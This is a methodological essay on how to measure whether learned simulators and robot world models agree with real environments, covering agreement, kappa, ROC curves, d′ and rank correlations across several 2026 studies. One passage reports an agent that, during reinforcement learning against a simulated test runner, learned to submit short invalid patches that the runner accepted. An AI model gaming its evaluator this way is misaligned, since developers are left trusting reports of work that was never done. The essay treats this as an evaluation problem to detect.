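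| Environment and agent | Simulator that fails every task | Word2World | BehR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 93.5% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| TextWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 57.5% | 90.5% |
| TextWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | 96.5% | 65.0% | 82.0% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the trained simulator agrees with the real environment less often than a simulator that marks every task as failed. For Qwen3-0.6B on WebShop, agreement is as high as 91.0% or 92.5% because the agent passed only 13 of the 200 real tasks. Marking all 200 as failed would give 93.5% agreement.

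The do-nothing simulator fails every task, so it is still useless for identifying real passes, and its kappa is 0. The paper reports the number of false passes for this agent, which together with the success rates determines all four cells of the table. Word2World has 2 correct passes, 7 false passes, 11 false fails and 180 correct fails, for a kappa of 0.14. The BehR model has 3, 5, 10 and 182, for a kappa of 0.25. Both trained simulators therefore identify real passes better than chance, though they miss most of them. The BehR model's higher sensitivity comes from one additional correct pass.

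When an agent nearly always succeeds, a simulator should be compared with one that passes the agent on every task. In TextWorld, a simulator that did this would agree with GPT-5's real results on all 200 games. In general, raw agreement should be reported with the larger of r and 1 − r, where r is the agent's real success rate, because a simulator can reach that level by giving every task the same result. Developers who can choose their tasks will learn most from a set on which the agent passes about half, since such a simulator would then agree on only about 50% of tasks.

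### Errors that cancel in the success rate

False passes and false fails offset each other in the success rate:

s − r = (b − c) ÷ n

Qwen3-32B, for example, passed 33 WebShop tasks (16.5%) in the real environment and 31 (15.5%) in the BehR model's simulation. Huang and colleagues report that 15 of the simulated passes were false. That implies the agent passed only 16 tasks in both environments and failed 17 in the simulator that it passed in the real one. These counts give 84.0% agreement, against a reported 83.9%.

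Success rates alone limit agreement only loosely. With success rates s and r, agreement can be anything from |s + r − 1| to 1 − |s − r|, which for this agent means from 68% to 99%. Some evaluations still compare only the success rates. *PiL-World* (2026), which introduces a video model for testing robot policies, defines agreement as the absolute difference between the real and imagined success rates. Its judges label both the real and the imagined version of each subtask, so the same labels would also yield a two-by-two table of passes and failures, which would show the errors that cancel out in the success rates.

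McNemar's test checks whether a simulator leans towards passing or failing. If it had no lean, each wrong verdict would be equally likely to be a false pass or a false fail, and a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 wrong verdicts, it is better to calculate the probability directly from the binomial distribution. For Qwen3-1.7B in TextWorld, the statistic is 66.1 with Word2World and 28.4 with BehR, so both simulators clearly lean towards passing. For Qwen3-32B on WebShop with BehR, it is 0.125, which gives no sign of a lean. The test does not measure how often a simulator is wrong, because correct verdicts do not enter the formula. A simulator with 16 false passes and 16 false fails gets a statistic of zero whether it was tested on 40 tasks or 4,000.

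In *DreamTrue*, Li and colleagues ran four robot policies on 60 scenes each in RoboTwin, a physics simulator that served as the reference. They gave two video models the first images and the complete sequence of recorded actions from each run, and the models generated videos of what should have happened. Human annotators judged whether each video showed a success, without knowing which model had made it.

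| Video model | Correct passes | False passes | False fails | Correct fails | Agreement | Excess in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 83 | 26 | 13 | 118 | 83.8% | 5.42 points |
| DreamTrue | 85 | 12 | 11 | 132 | 90.4% | 0.42 points |

DreamTrue gets 23 of its 240 verdicts wrong, but the errors mostly cancel, so its overall success rate is almost exactly right. They cancel less well in smaller groups. When Li and colleagues divided the episodes into 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting, with ten episodes in each, the simulated success rate was off by 7.08 percentage points on average. A team comparing policies on one task would face errors of about that size.

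Ctrl-World had 26 false passes and 13 false fails, which is borderline evidence that it leans toward passing tasks. McNemar's statistic is 4.33, just above the significance threshold, while the binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.053. The calculated kappas, 0.67 for Ctrl-World and 0.80 for DreamTrue, are far higher than any in TextWorld or WebShop. The tasks were easier to simulate in one respect, because the video models followed fixed actions. The policies never had to react to the generated images, so an early error in the video could not change what the robot did next.

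Elsewhere, false passes have been most common among weak policies, as in TextWorld. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested a robot policy at several stages of training in video models and in a physics simulator, with the policy reacting to the generated images. Two of the video models, including Ctrl-World, overestimated success, most of all for the policy's weaker versions. The paper suggests that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations still overestimates success when a policy departs from them.

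### Simulated test results for software patches

In software engineering, a real verdict comes from running a project's tests on the agent's patch, usually in a Docker container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the container with language models. One of these reads the patch and the tests, predicts the test report, and gives a pass or fail verdict. The researchers compared verdicts from four models with real test runs on patches for SWE-Bench-Verified. They trained two of the models, SWR-32B and SWR-72B, for this task, and the other two are general-purpose models.

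| Simulated test runner | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| SWR-32B | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| SWR-72B | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

Accuracy means raw agreement, and recall means sensitivity. The three figures in each row imply that about 55% of the patches passed in the real environment, so a simulator that passed every patch would be about 55% accurate. At that base rate, SWR-72B's accuracy of 77.0% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. Qwen3-1.7B's agreement in TextWorld was higher, at 82%, but its kappa was only 0.17.

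MiniMax-M2.1 and SWR-72B have nearly the same F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 0.790 and 0.794, but they make different errors. By calculation, MiniMax-M2.1 correctly fails about 56% of the bad patches, against about 72% for SWR-72B. This rate, called specificity, is more useful than F1 for a team that wants to keep broken code out of a product. F1 does not count correct fails, and a simulator that passed every patch would still score about 0.71.

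The results may also make the approach look better than it is. Sun and colleagues give the simulator the reference solution to each problem and hide it from the agent. A team whose problems have no known solution could not do this, and its simulator might well be less accurate.

The 77% covers only the final verdict. A second trained model simulates the output of commands the agent runs while it works. When Sun and colleagues gave an agent this simulated output but kept the real tests at the end, it solved 60.2% of the problems, compared with 68.4% with real output. A fully simulated evaluation would combine both sources of error.

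False passes can also become more common when developers train an agent against the simulator. When Sun and colleagues tried a version of the test runner that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent began to submit short, invalid patches during reinforcement learning, and the runner accepted them. A two-by-two table compiled from ordinary patches would have underestimated the error rate on these patches, so developers need to compile a new table after such training.

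### Agreement on single tool calls

Other studies check the simulator one tool call at a time. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of personal applications, including the workplace platform Lark. They sent many valid and invalid calls to the real tools, recorded the responses, and had a language model write a program that behaved the same way. As a baseline, they built a second imitation from the documentation alone. They tested both on 50 recorded Lark interactions, 25 successful and 25 failed. A false pass here is an invalid call that the imitation accepts.

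| Imitation built from | Correct passes | False passes | False fails | Correct fails | Agreement | Kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 12 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 58% | 0.16 |
| Recorded calls | 23 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 94% | 0.88 |

Half the interactions were successes by design, so a simulator that always predicted success, or always predicted failure, would score exactly 50%. The 94% is therefore not inflated by an uneven split. The documentation-only version rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to constraints that the model invented. With only 25 cases of each kind, however, the estimates are imprecise. Correctly rejecting 24 of 25 invalid calls gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of about 80% to 99%.

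Before each test, Wang and colleagues also restored the data that the real application had held at that moment, such as its users and calendars. This isolates errors in the program's logic, as they intended, but excludes errors that build up when an agent changes the data over many steps. Agreement on calls also does not imply equal agreement on tasks. If a task needed ten calls and each had an independent 94% chance of matching, all ten would match 54% of the time. Agreement on whether the agent completes the task could be higher, because an agent can recover from some mismatches.

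### Failures with different causes

A correct fail in the two-by-two table means only that the agent failed in both the simulator and the real environment. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether robot policies fail in the same way in video models as in a reference environment. In its largest comparison, five policies each attempted 20 RoboTwin tasks from 50 starting scenes per task, then repeated the runs in seven video models. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error (such as choosing the wrong object) or an execution error (such as dropping the right one), and noted the stage at which the task went wrong. A third expert settled disagreements.

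In one task, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size. The table gives the share of all runs in which a policy called FastWAM failed at each stage, in the reference environment and in two of the video models:

| Stage of failure | Reference | A2World | DW05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a block | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Grasping the small block | 66% | 20% | 20% |
| Moving it to the right | 0% | 10% | 10% |
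| Placing a block | 16% | 44% | 24% |
| Other stages | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Total | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The policy's failure rates, 88% and 90%, differ by only two percentage points, so it must have failed in both the reference and A2World on at least 39 of the 50 scenes. The full list of stages implies that it failed at the same stage in both on at most 20 scenes. On at least 19 scenes, therefore, a table of passes and failures would record agreement even though the task went wrong at different stages. Developers who relied on A2World would work on how the robot places blocks, when its main difficulty is picking up the small one.

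Failures also vary between repeated runs in the same environment, so Zhang and colleagues ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time and compared the results. The frequencies of planning and execution errors differed by 6.1 percentage points on average between the two RoboTwin runs, and by 15.9 to 33.5 points between RoboTwin and the video models. Chance therefore explains only part of the mismatch.

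They also measured whether policies that fail more often at a given stage in the reference do so in the video models. For DW05, the average correlation across policies was 0.597 for success rates but only 0.052 for failures at particular stages. The corresponding correlations for the two reference runs were 0.942 and 0.903. DW05 had the highest success-rate correlation of the seven models, but it was still well below 0.942, so the benchmark does not show whether a simulator with near-perfect agreement on outcomes would also place failures at the wrong stages.

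Zhang and colleagues also tested six of the models against a real humanoid robot, on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The models' average errors in how often planning and execution failed ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points. The team did not repeat the real runs, so it is unclear how much of the error is due to chance.

A video model can also miss the conditions that cause a failure. In a RoboTwin task that involves adjusting a bottle, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when Zhang and colleagues turned the bottle by a further 20 degrees. Of the seven video models, four predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had looked for pairs of scenes with large differences in success, then measured the differences again with new runs, which guards against selecting pairs that differed only by luck. Across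 60 such pairs and seven models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change.

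## Telling a more accurate simulator from a merely stricter one

In TextWorld, the BehR model gave Qwen3-1.7B half as many false passes as Word2World did, but it also gave fewer passes overall, 39 instead of 75. Developers can reduce false passes in any simulator without improving it. For example, they could toss a coin for each simulated pass and record a failure whenever it lands tails. This would remove about half of the false passes, but it would also turn about half of the correct passes into false fails.

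This coin toss adds no information about the agent, but on average it raises agreement with the real environment whenever fewer than half of the simulated passes are real, because it then corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. Only 8% of Qwen3-1.7B's passes in Word2World were real, so almost any change that made the simulator stricter would look like an improvement. For an agent that passes most real tasks, the coin toss would usually lower agreement.

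### Operating points and the ROC curve

A simulator's operating point is a pair of error rates: the share of real failures it passes and the share of real passes it fails. Making the simulator stricter lowers the first rate and raises the second. If a new simulator lowers both, it separates real passes from real failures better than the old one. If one rate falls and the other rises, developers need to know what error rates the old simulator would have had at the same strictness to tell whether the new one is more accurate.

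A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows whether a simulator is more accurate or only stricter. Its horizontal axis is the share of real failures that the simulator passes, and its vertical axis is the share of real passes that it passes (the sensitivity). Each level of strictness gives one point on the curve. A simulator that passes runs at random lies on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

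Drawing the curve requires a score for each task instead of a single verdict. In an invented example, an agent passes four tasks in reality and fails four others, and developers run each task five times in the simulator. The four real passes succeed in 5, 4, 4 and 2 of the simulated runs, and the four real failures in 4, 2, 1 and 0. The developers can then choose how many successful runs a task needs to count as a pass:

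| Successful runs required | Real passes kept | False passes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 8 |

All four rows describe the same simulator. The area under its curve is the probability that a randomly chosen real pass has a higher score than a randomly chosen real failure, with ties counting as half. Here the real passes score higher in 13.5 of the 16 possible comparisons, so the area is 0.84. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Changing the required number of runs does not change the area.

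Repeated runs are useful only if the simulator or the agent varies between them. If a separate model judges success and gives a numerical score, developers can use that score instead. They can also vary the strictness directly, for example by changing how close an object must end up to its target or by giving the judge more lenient instructions. Changing the step limit is less suitable because it may affect what the agent has time to do as well as how strict the simulator is.

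### Summaries of a single operating point

Most papers on simulators report only one operating point. The simplest summary is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals the share of real passes that the simulator also passes minus the share of real failures that it passes. It is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. Unlike the area, it depends on how strict the simulator is. In the example above, it is 0.25 in the first and last rows and 0.5 in the other two.

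Signal detection theory offers a measure that is meant to stay the same as strictness changes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for it and describe its uses in psychology, where people have to tell two kinds of stimuli apart. Applied to a simulator, the theory assumes that each task has a hidden score and that the simulator passes every task above a cut-off. The scores of real passes and real failures follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and the criterion c describes where the cut-off lies:

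d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real passes that the simulator also passes, and F is the share of real failures that it passes. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is negative for a lenient simulator and positive for a strict one. If the assumption of equal spread is right, moving the cut-off changes c but not d′. That assumption cannot be tested with a single operating point.

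### Strictness in TextWorld

The middle column below shows the average result of randomly changing 36 of Word2World's 75 passes for Qwen3-1.7B to failures, to match the BehR model's 39 passes. All values are calculated from the published counts.

| | Word2World | Word2World after random overturning | BehR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real passes kept, of 7 | 6 | 3.1 | 5 |
| False passes, of 193 real failures | 69 | 35.9 | 34 |
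| Agreement | 65.0% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Youden's index | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| d′ | 1.43 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| Criterion c | −0.35 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random overturning reproduces about 15 percentage points of the 17-point rise in agreement, so the rise is very weak evidence that the BehR model is more accurate.

The BehR model kept more real passes than random overturning would on average, but that is an easy standard to beat, because a simulator can also become stricter by failing the doubtful cases first. If Word2World's d′ stayed at 1.43 and its cut-off rose until it had as few false passes as the BehR model, it would keep 4.8 of the 7 real passes. The BehR model kept 5, which is almost exactly what a higher cut-off alone would produce.

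Seven real passes are too few to show whether the BehR model is more accurate or merely stricter. Its d′ would have been 2.00 if it had kept one more of them, and 1.11 if it had kept one fewer. If it had overturned Word2World's passes at random, it would still have kept five or more of the six correct ones about 12% of the time. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 86% to 71% with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 125 real passes, if the two simulators' errors are unrelated. Qwen3-1.7B would have to play about 3,600 games to get that many.

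False passes fell most for Qwen3-0.6B, but it failed every real game, so its results can't show whether a simulator distinguishes real passes from real failures. Changing any 66 of Word2World's 85 passes for this agent to failures would give exactly the BehR model's 19 false passes and 90.5% agreement.

### The case that the BehR model is more accurate

Huang and colleagues argue that their training improves calibration "rather than merely shifting one operating point". They cite WebShop, where agreement rose by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points for all six Qwen3 agents and false passes never increased. A stricter simulator could also raise agreement there, because these agents fail most real WebShop tasks. But the BehR model is not stricter with every agent, since simulated success rates fell for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B and rose for Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

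The published figures are sufficient to run the random-overturning test on two WebShop agents. For Qwen3-32B, the counts behind the table are reconstructed from its success rates and false passes, and the agreement rate calculated from them is within 0.1 percentage points of the reported one.

| Agent | Simulated passes | | Real passes kept | | Agreement | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Word2World | BehR | Word2World | BehR | Word2World | Random overturning | BehR |
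| Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 8 | 2 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 91.0% | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38 | 31 | 17 of 33 | 16 of 33 | 81.5% | 81.9% | 84.0% |

Strictness explains little of the gain for either agent. For Qwen3-0.6B, both kinds of error decreased, which greater strictness alone cannot produce, but the improvement is only three verdicts.

The figures reported for Qwen3-8B cannot all describe the same 200 tasks, which weakens what might have been the best evidence of a more accurate simulator rather than a merely stricter one. False passes fell from 17 to 12 while simulated passes rose from 33 to 34, so correct passes should have risen from 16 to 22. Those counts would mean agreement of 85.0% and 90.5%, but the paper reports 77.8% and 81.0%.

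Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence from replaying agents' simulated actions in the real environment. A simulator that only recorded more failures would not make those actions work more often, but BehR training usually raised the pairwise consistency ratio and never lowered it. In TextWorld, Qwen3-8B's simulated passes dropped from 200 to 194, while its successful replays rose from 129 to 135. When Huang and colleagues matched simulated and real runs step by step, the share of steps with the same action was also higher for the BehR model in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 16 percentage points.

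Some of the added strictness probably comes from following the game's rules more closely. In the TextWorld game with the lettuce, the agent tried to "rest" the lettuce on the stove. The BehR model rejected the verb, as the real game would, and the agent then used "put" and finished. The BehR models are probably somewhat more accurate than the Word2World models, but the main evidence for this is the replays. The large drop in false passes for the two weakest agents could have happened without any gain in accuracy.

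### Measuring optimism only on failures

Robotics researchers often call a tendency towards false passes "optimism". *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines optimism bias as the share of failing action sequences for which a robot video model shows the task succeeding, which is the false-pass rate among real failures. This measure excludes successful sequences, so a model that showed every attempt failing would have a perfect score.

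Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations and reported "bias resistance", which is one minus the optimism bias. It ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. Wan 2.1, a general-purpose video generator, scored highest, but it showed the task being completed in only 58% of videos made from normal instructions. Based on a pilot study, they caution that this model's low measured bias may reflect videos too poor to show a recognisable success.

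Further training on successful robot demonstrations had the opposite effect on DreamDojo-2B, a video model conditioned on a robot's motor commands. Its completion rate on normal actions rose from 14% to 92%, and its bias resistance fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A model that just showed success more often would change in the same way, so the drop in bias resistance doesn't prove that it got worse at recognising failures.

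The measurement also differs from the definition. A judging model compares seven late frames from a video of the normal actions with the matching frames from a video of altered actions, such as releasing an object too early. If at least four pairs look the same, the video model counts as optimistic. A model that showed the robot dropping the object in both videos would count as optimistic, even though it never predicted success. The judge matched human labels 87.8% of the time. Its vote count, from 0 to 7, could also be used to draw an ROC curve.

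### CureWM and the cost of fewer false passes

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured errors on successes as well as on failures. They worked mainly with Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts future images and a value for how successful the actions will be. They counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success. Their "false-positive rate" is the rate of false fails, the share of successes that the model predicts will fail.

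Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, starts with recorded successful demonstrations and alters the actions partway through, for instance by weakening the grip or tilting the wrist. They borrowed the types of alteration from MiraBench but executed every altered sequence in LIBERO, a physics simulator that served as the reference, instead of assuming that each alteration causes a failure. In the main test set, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Even at the greatest severity, making the arm overshoot the object caused a failure in only 8 of 56 attempts. MiraBench uses a different robot and settings, so its share of real failures may be higher, but the result shows why researchers should execute altered actions before labelling them.

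Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 242 of these failures and 580 successes, together with its original data. A baseline model received the same number of training steps on the original data alone. The altered training sequences all came from LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites.

| Suite | Failures predicted to succeed | | Successes predicted to fail | | Area under the ROC curve | |
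|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Baseline | CureWM | Baseline | CureWM | Baseline | CureWM |
| Goal | 79.5% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 38.0% | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.0% | 47.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 0.522 | 0.629 |
| Object | 53.8% | 37.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 0.466 | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.483 | 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, CureWM was both stricter and more accurate than the baseline. It predicted failure for more of the successful sequences, but the area under the curve rose from chance level to 0.743, and changing the cut-off does not affect that area. Changing the baseline's predicted successes to failures at random, until it predicted as many successes as CureWM, would have lowered agreement from about 55% to 48%, whereas CureWM raised it to about 64%. On LIBERO-Spatial, both error rates fell, although none of the altered training sequences came from that suite.

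On LIBERO-10, the model predicts success for only 2.5% of failures, by far the lowest rate in the table. This low optimism is misleading on its own, because the model also predicts failure for 99.4% of successes. A different cut-off would not help much, because the area under the ROC curve is 0.493, about the same as chance (0.5).

The 30.2% is also the best of four results. Xu and colleagues trained three more CureWM models, which predicted success for 37.6% to 43.0% of the LIBERO-Goal failures, though all four were far below the baseline. Most of the test demonstrations were also in the original training data, and only 53 of the 484 failures came from the rest. On those 53, predicted successes fell from 28.3% to 11.3%.

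### Training that mostly makes a model stricter

Xu and colleagues also compared two sources of failures. They trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures from the released policy's attempts at the tasks. Both models also trained on the same successful sequences, for the same number of steps. The mean values below are for LIBERO-Goal.

| Training data | Failures predicted to succeed | Mean value for failures | Mean value for successes | Difference |
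|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the policy's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but mainly by lowering the values of both failures and successes. Altered demonstrations lowered the values of failures much more and left those of successes nearly unchanged, possibly because an altered sequence is identical to a successful one up to the alteration, which makes the cause of the failure easier to learn. Xu and colleagues note that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of failures, so they cannot attribute the result to this similarity alone.

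In another run, every altered sequence was deliberately labelled a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The model trained on these labels predicted success on only 10.3% of the failures in the training data, compared with 16.9% for CureWM, so a check for optimism on those failures alone would have favoured the model with the wrong labels. But its mean value for successful actions was just 0.147, and it predicted success on 57.9% of new failures, nearly twice as often as CureWM.

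Xu and colleagues also applied CureWM to the video model Ctrl-World and tested it on a real robot arm that moved a cup. They compared the final predicted images with images of the recorded success and the recorded failure. For 30 failing action sequences, the baseline's prediction was closer to the success in 27 cases and CureWM's in 10. A positive score means that a prediction is closer to the success. In the first half of this test, the average score fell from 0.184 to −0.027 for failing actions, but only from 0.249 to 0.224 for successful ones. The model therefore mainly changed its predictions for failures. Human raters, who did not know which model had made each video, saw a success in none of CureWM's 15 predictions for failing actions and in 8 of 15 from the model before this training.

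All these tests use fixed action sequences. Xu and colleagues did not test whether CureWM ranks policies more accurately, and a policy that reacts to the predicted images could still lead the model into situations its training did not cover.

### What a single area can hide

A high area under the curve can come from failures that are easy to recognise. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots, on 20,992 attempts at a task. The area was 0.813 for successes against all failures, but 0.372 against failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, so Robometer usually scored these failures above real successes. Against all other failures, the area was 0.959. The overall area is the average of the last two areas, weighted by the number of failures of each kind, so it would fall if wrong-object failures became more common.

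CureWM's gain was also uneven. The area rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weakened grip, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early release and from 0.41 to 0.72 for a tilted wrist, but hardly changed for the other three alterations. The tilted wrist accounts for about 70% of the additional false fails. Xu and colleagues calculated the area separately for sequences with the same type and severity of alteration, to check whether the model had only learned which alterations tend to cause failure. The average over the 21 groups rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model also got better at separating successes from failures within a group.

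The area under the curve can also differ between tasks. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) tested whether robots succeed more often when a model's predictions of future states are more consistent. The area was above 0.9 for many tasks and near 0.5 for some, typically those where a failed robot barely moved, which made its future easy to predict. The published curves include only tasks on which successes had higher consistency than failures, so their average would overstate how well consistency predicts success in general.

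### A test for greater accuracy

Developers who want to know whether a new simulator is more accurate can compare it with the old one as follows:

1. Choose agents that both pass and fail many real tasks. An agent that passes about half of 250 tasks provides roughly 125 real passes and 125 real failures, enough to detect a change of about 15 percentage points in either error rate when the rates are low.

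2. Report all four counts for each agent and simulator, from which readers can calculate both error rates. Pooling agents can hide differences in how the simulator treats them. If both error rates fall by more than chance would explain, the new simulator is more accurate for that agent and no further adjustment is needed.

3. If only one error rate falls, compare the simulators at the same number of passes. The best way is to score the old simulator's tasks by repeated runs or a judge's ratings, then choose the cut-off that gives as many passes as the new simulator. Whichever simulator keeps more real passes at that point is more accurate there. Without scores, developers can overturn passes at random, but a new simulator that beats this standard may still be only stricter. If the new simulator is the more lenient one, they should adjust its verdicts instead.

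4. Use agents and tasks that played no part in training the simulator or choosing its cut-off. Qwen3-8B's pairwise ratio on WebShop rose from 0.345 to 0.483 with a BehR model whose training reward also relied on Qwen3-8B. When Huang and colleagues used a Ministral model in the reward instead, the ratio stayed at 0.345, and with a Llama model it reached only 0.379. The pattern is not universal, since Qwen3-32B did best with the Ministral reward, at 0.576. But a developer who had tested only Qwen3-8B would have expected too much from the method.

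## Measuring whether the order of agents is preserved

Teams often use a simulator to find out which of several agents is best. The simulated success rates don't have to be accurate for this purpose, as long as better agents still get higher rates. To check the order, researchers calculate each agent's success rate in the simulator and in the real environment, then compare the two lists.

### Five statistics

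In this invented example, developers test the same four agents in reality and in three simulators:

| Agent | Real | Near-swap simulator | Wide-swap simulator | Uneven simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 70% | 20% |

The near-swap simulator reverses B and C, which are 10 percentage points apart in the real environment. The wide-swap simulator reverses C and D, which are 40 points apart. The uneven simulator gets the order right but puts A far ahead of the rest.

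Below, R_i and S_i are the real and simulated success rates of agent i, R̄ and S̄ are their averages, and N is the number of agents.

**Pearson's correlation** measures how close the agents lie to a straight line when their simulated rates are plotted against their real ones:

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) ÷ √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²)

For the near-swap simulator, the real rates differ from their average by 30, 10, 0 and −40 points, and the simulated rates differ from theirs by 20, 0, 10 and −30. The products of these paired differences sum to 1,800. Dividing by √(2,600 × 1,400), or about 1,908, gives an r of 0.94.

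**Spearman's correlation** is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of rates. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between an agent's real and simulated rank. In the near-swap simulator, B and C are each one place off, so ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.80.

**Kendall's correlation** compares the agents two at a time. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are reversed,

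τ = (C − D) ÷ (N(N − 1) ÷ 2)

Four agents form six pairs. The near-swap simulator gets five right and one wrong, so τ is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

**The share of pairs ordered correctly** is C divided by the number of pairs, here 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1) ÷ 2, so it contains the same information as Kendall's correlation but is easier to explain.

**Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)** weights each reversed pair by the real gap between the two agents. It takes the largest such gap for each agent, or zero if the agent is in no reversed pair, and averages over the agents:

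MMRV = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × [1 if (S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j), otherwise 0]

In the near-swap simulator, the largest gaps are 0, 10, 10 and 0 points, so MMRV is 5 points, usually written as 0.05. The best possible MMRV is 0, whereas the best possible value for the other four statistics is 1.

| Statistic | Near-swap | Wide-swap | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
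| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pairs ordered correctly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| MMRV | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

None of the five shows whether the success rates are right. *ProWorld* (2026), which introduces a video model for testing robot policies, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Its line of best fit is 0.82x + 10.5, where x is the real success rate in percent, so the line would predict a success rate of about 10% for a policy that always fails.

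### Why SIMPLER's developers introduced MMRV

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced MMRV in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built SIMPLER, a set of physics simulations of two common robot setups, and compared publicly available policies in the simulations and on the real robots over about 1,500 runs. They wanted a policy that beats another in reality to beat it in simulation too, but did not expect to reproduce real success rates.

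Spearman's correlation seems well suited to that aim, but it ignores how far apart the agents are. It is 0.80 for both the near-swap simulator, which reverses two agents that are 10 points apart, and the wide-swap simulator, which reverses two that are 40 points apart, although the second mistake is much worse. A small gap in the real environment may also be due to chance, in which case the simulator could have the right order. MMRV, in contrast, is four times as high for the wide-swap simulator as for the near-swap one.

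Pearson's correlation does distinguish those two simulators, but it penalises the uneven one even though that simulator would lead a team to the right choice every time. Li and colleagues also point out that it ignores the range of the real rates, so if all the policies are about equally good, small random differences can change r drastically. They therefore report MMRV alongside Pearson's correlation.

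MMRV cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst agents, so 0.04 is poor for agents within 5 points of each other and good for agents 90 points apart. It is also an average, so adding agents that the simulator ranks correctly lowers it. Four such agents would halve the wide-swap simulator's MMRV to 0.10, though C and D would still be reversed. For the same reason, a low MMRV does not limit how much a team could lose on a single choice.

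### How the statistics treat ties

Simulators often give several agents the same success rate, especially when the tasks are so easy in simulation that strong agents pass them all. For Spearman's correlation, tied agents share the average of the ranks they occupy. The simplified formula then no longer applies, and researchers have to calculate Pearson's correlation of the ranks. A version of Kendall's correlation called τ-b keeps C − D in the numerator but divides by

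√((P − T_R) × (P − T_S))

where P is the number of pairs, and T_R and T_S are the numbers of pairs tied in reality and in the simulator. For the share of pairs ordered correctly, a tie can count as an error or as half right, so papers should state which rule they use.

When two agents have the same simulated rate, MMRV counts a violation only for the weaker agent. S_i < S_j is false whichever agent is i, but R_i < R_j is true when i is the weaker agent, and this mismatch is a violation. When i is the stronger agent, both comparisons are false, so there is no violation. A tie in the real rates adds nothing to the score because the gap between them is zero.

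A simulator that gave every agent the same rate would have an MMRV equal to the average gap in the real environment between each agent and the best one. The correlations would be undefined.

### The order of agents in TextWorld

Huang and colleagues publish the success rates of five agents in TextWorld. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show each agent's largest violation in percentage points.

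| Agent | Real | Word2World | BehR | Violation, Word2World | Violation, BehR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 42.5% | 9.5% | 3.5 | 0 |
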